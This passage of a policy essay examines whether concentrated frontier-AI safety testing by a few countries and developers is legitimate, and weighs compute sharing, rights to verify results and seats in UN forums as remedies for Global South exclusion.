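Only the developer can give access to a withheld model, so the argument is right about access but exaggerates the importance of chips. It also seems to assume that each country must do its own checking, which Buchanan and Keohane would not demand. They expect a loose network of outside groups, some of which gather information while others interpret it or make it usable for legislators and the public. A Ghanaian citizen could reasonably rely on a good university group in Brazil if the group was independent of the developer and published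 enough for others to follow its reasoning.

#### Do only a few countries have the means?

Very few countries can test withheld models, but the claim that testing is concentrated is much weaker for open-weight models. "Countries" is also slightly misleading, since a university in Ohio has no more right to see an unreleased model than one in Accra.

The two universities still differ in that voters in Ohio can elect people who could pass a law requiring developers to open their models to inspection, whereas people in Ghana have no such control over an American company or the US government. Scharpf similarly argues that democracies can tolerate independent central banks and regulators because an elected legislature set their purposes and can overrule them.

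Countries outside the main centres may also have more influence than the argument allows. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, challenge the assumption that countries in the Global South can play only a marginal role in preventing an AI catastrophe. All three were then affiliated with the ILINA Program in Nairobi. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter because developers might train advanced models in data centres there, or depend on workers there to rate models' answers during training. Local groups might also turn an open-weight model into a more dangerous one. In each case, those countries' rules would affect everyone's safety.

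Some of these forms of influence look weaker than they did in 2023. Most new computing power has gone to the United States, so a decision about data centres in Brazil or India is less likely to affect the training of a frontier model. The point about open-weight models has held up better, because people can modify them wherever they can get a few chips. A safety regime that excludes those places would have a gap, so the major AI powers have a selfish reason to include them.

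#### How much of the conclusion follows?

The table applies Buchanan and Keohane's conditions to frontier testing as it stood in late 2026.

| Condition | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Members of the Network joined voluntarily | Most democracies have no part in it, and companies' own tests need no country's consent |
| No persistent serious injustice | Testers are not known to have violated basic human rights | Some tests have put outsiders' computer systems at risk |
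| Benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed | Testers found weaknesses that developers then fixed | More testing in local languages would cost little and probably find more |
| Conduct that matches stated aims | State institutes publish their methods and many of their tests' limits | Access has sometimes depended on nationality, however secure the tester was |
| Information for outsiders | Public reports and free testing software | Heavy redactions and no general right to repeat a test |

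This evidence does not show that all oversight is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane would count it in a flawed institution's favour if the alternative were worse, and without the British and American institutes, people would know less about dangerous models. The usual response to a flawed but useful institution is to reform it.

But a good source of information doesn't automatically have the authority to decide what risks other people should accept. Someone in Jakarta has decent reason to believe the British institute's finding that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks, but much less reason to accept a private agreement between a company and the White House about which countries may prepare for such attacks. Scharpf's point about important interests explains the difference, because a decision about access, unlike a published finding, can leave a country exposed.

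### Could a few good testers serve everyone?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that if a few skilled teams find the dangerous flaws and developers fix them, everyone is safer, including people who had no say. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a paper in 2025 that examined AI safety in these terms. Work on a public good doesn't need to be spread evenly, so perhaps the countries best able to do it should go ahead.

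This defence works well for some dangers. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, so a British test that stops a model from helping to make one protects people in Peru as much as people in Britain. It would be foolish to wait for Peru to repeat the test before acting on the result.

The defence is weaker where risks differ from place to place. Scharpf describes a similar argument about the EU, that purely technical rules which make everyone better off need no democratic approval. He replies that such rules nearly always create losers as well as winners. A developer with limited time might improve a model's refusals in English but not in Kiswahili. The average user would then be safer, but Kenyans might not be. It took Kiswahili speakers to notice that kind of failure in the Network's tests.

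Testers also have to decide which harms to look for. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy has separate categories for environmental risks and for risks to African values, such as the erosion of native knowledge. In May 2026, two civil society groups, CCG and GNI, asked the UN to extend "AI safety" beyond dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons and give more attention to human rights and the exploitation of workers who label training data (CCG and GNI, 2026). Testing institutes could lose focus if they took on all of this, and a team that is good at testing for hacking risks may be bad at judging working conditions. But most of the world has little influence over the priorities that are already being set.

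Not all safety knowledge is a public good, either. Findings that evaluators report privately to developers benefit outsiders only indirectly.

Concentration also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, since developers choose most of their outside evaluators and often pay them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the people who check an institution should not have interests too close to its own. They also argue that a large, scattered group of watchers gives insiders a constant reason to behave well that a small expert group can't, because insiders never know which pieces of information outsiders hold or when someone will put them together. If they are right, additional testing groups are useful even if they are less skilled than the existing ones.

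Finally, the few testers can lose access too. A request from the White House put Britain's early access in doubt, even though Britain had more testing experience than almost anyone. Countries that rely on British tests therefore depend on the US government's permission as well as on British skill.

### Security and the number of testers

Each new tester adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is then about 10% with ten organisations and about 40% with fifty. This growing risk is a valid objection to giving every national institute its own copy of the model or an unrestricted account.

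*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), an Oxford white paper, takes this objection seriously. It describes how the potential misuse of AI leads frontier states to adopt restrictive policies, and it treats safety assurance as one of three solutions, alongside aligning countries' interests and designing institutions for wider participation. Abungu and Adan worked on both this paper and the Nairobi paper, so concern about security does not come only from rich countries.

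Countries could share a secure laboratory, so that ten of them would add one organisation to the list instead of ten. Testers can check most published results without a model's weights. Buchanan and Keohane accept that transparency can sometimes do harm, so they propose a strong presumption in its favour that good reasons can overcome. Under that standard, a developer could withhold the details of an attack but would have to explain why.

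### The comparison with aircraft

People board foreign-built aircraft every day without asking their own government to repeat the manufacturer's tests. Most countries lack the expertise to certify an airliner and rely heavily on American or European regulators, and few people call that illegitimate. Anyone who thinks similar reliance would be illegitimate for AI needs to explain why AI is different.

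AI testing has no treaty comparable to aviation's and lacks several other features of the aviation system. Nearly every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets minimum standards, and a country must recognise another's certificate of airworthiness only if the certificate meets those standards. The regulator in a country importing an aircraft can ask for the technical evidence and do its own review. After an accident, the country where it happened normally has the right to lead the investigation, even if it builds no aircraft.

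The Boeing 737 MAX shows why these rights matter. American regulators certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China, Ethiopia and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. Foreign certification is acceptable partly because other countries can stop relying on it when it fails, and have enough information to know when to do so.

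The comparison therefore suggests that most countries don't need to test frontier models themselves, just as they don't need to certify airliners. They still need agreed minimum standards, access to the evidence, and a way to investigate when something goes wrong on their territory.

### Compute, verification and a seat

Proposals to reduce the concentration of oversight often treat three remedies as one. They solve different problems.

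| Remedy | What a country could do with it | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A share of compute | Study open-weight models, train researchers, build local benchmarks | Access to closed models and influence over rules |
| A right to verify results | Repeat important tests or inspect the evidence behind them | Control over which risks count and what follows from a failure |
| A seat where rules are made | Help set standards and priorities | Independent knowledge of whether anyone meets them |

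A government that receives GPUs mostly gains a research computer, though it may well believe it has joined the oversight of AI. The computer is worth having, but it wouldn't have helped anyone test Mythos 5.1.

#### Sharing compute

CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Uganda, supports a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The project would link research centres through a central hub and give researchers from developing countries access to public computing. CIPESA's aim is broader than safety. It wants public alternatives to the few corporations that control most compute, and notes that even open-source models often run on those companies' machines.

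CERN is a good model for expensive research because its members jointly pay for a machine that none of them would build alone. Safety researchers in poorer countries would mostly need something much less expensive. But if a shared facility for them copied the residence rules of Europe's shared computers, it would exclude researchers in countries that couldn't afford to join.

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that might cover such costs. The fund would help countries that lack compute, data and skills, and member states then asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. Voluntary funding has a weakness as a basis for independent oversight, because the most likely donors are the governments and companies that the recipients would be checking. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has always been highly accountable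 to its biggest donors, but this does little for the people its decisions affect.

Compute is also only one of several shortages. Adan and Trager's team recommends near-term steps such as wider internet access, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. Most of these would help a country use AI as well as oversee it, so they are easier to justify to a finance minister than a testing laboratory. But they would take years to produce evaluators and would not oblige any developer to work with them.

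#### Verifying results

A right to verify could start small. When a developer relies on a test to justify a release, it could give qualified outsiders the questions, settings and scoring method, or at least let them repeat the test under supervision. This would take some staff time but would not require the developer to share the model's weights.

Full access to run new tests is a larger demand, and regional bodies are probably the most realistic way to meet it. ENISA already tests Mythos 5 for the European Union's 27 members, and an African equivalent could serve the African Union's 55. Ten attempts at a hacking test as long as the British institute's would cost at most about $125,000 at Mythos Preview's prices, or about $2,300 per member. Salaries and security would cost far more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of a public supercomputer.

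Nugraha proposes limited testing partnerships and a shared early-warning system for countries of the Global South, so that a bank regulator in one country could alert neighbouring countries to a new kind of attack. The proposal would be useful even if developers refused to cooperate, because governments can share what they know about incidents without anyone's permission. It would provide much less warning about unreleased models, which was the problem with Mythos.

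Researchers have started to build some of the necessary skills. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes a group whose founding partners include Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras in India, and ITS Rio in Brazil. The group's first projects cover tests in several languages, gender and safety, evaluation methods, health information systems, and procurement guidelines.

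The guidelines may matter most. A ministry that buys an AI system for hospitals can require test results in local languages and a chance to repeat the tests as conditions of the contract, without a treaty or a new institution. But this works only for products that a government buys, and a supplier may walk away from a small country rather than accept its conditions. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse if several countries set the same conditions.

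#### A seat where rules are made

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published the brief on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, is the widest forum for assessing evidence about AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions and first met in March 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva.

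The panel does well on inclusion. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its subjects include human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that such a body has to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns that institutions lose their authority when they lose this balance.

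But the panel assesses existing research and has no power to make a developer hand over a model or its records. Its experts from poorer countries can influence how the panel interprets evidence, but most of the evidence about frontier models will still come from developers and a few evaluators. In Scharpf's and Schmidt's terms, the panel improves the process and perhaps some of the input, but can do little to guarantee the output.

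The Tech Global Institute objected in its submission to the Geneva dialogue that regulatory frameworks from the Global North still dominate the debate, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) wanted the meeting to produce working institutions, built with the knowledge and participation of the global majority. Countries can sign a declaration that AI should benefit humanity without giving anything up, but an institution with the power to request evidence would reduce developers' secrecy, and the countries where they are based might well object.

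Abungu and colleagues are more hopeful about what a seat can achieve, because developing countries have changed international rules before. In disputes over patents, these countries argued that public health should come before intellectual property, and their argument affected the rules. A large number of countries with a persuasive case can sometimes make up for their lack of technical power.

The same paper also gives a reason for caution. In climate negotiations, some developing countries argued that moving away from fossil fuels would slow their economic growth. Abungu and colleagues consider what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as similarly crucial to their development. The countries might then use their seats to oppose strict safety rules, particularly rules that kept useful models from them. The resulting standards would have a better claim to represent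 the people they cover, but could still be weaker than those a few governments would have written alone.
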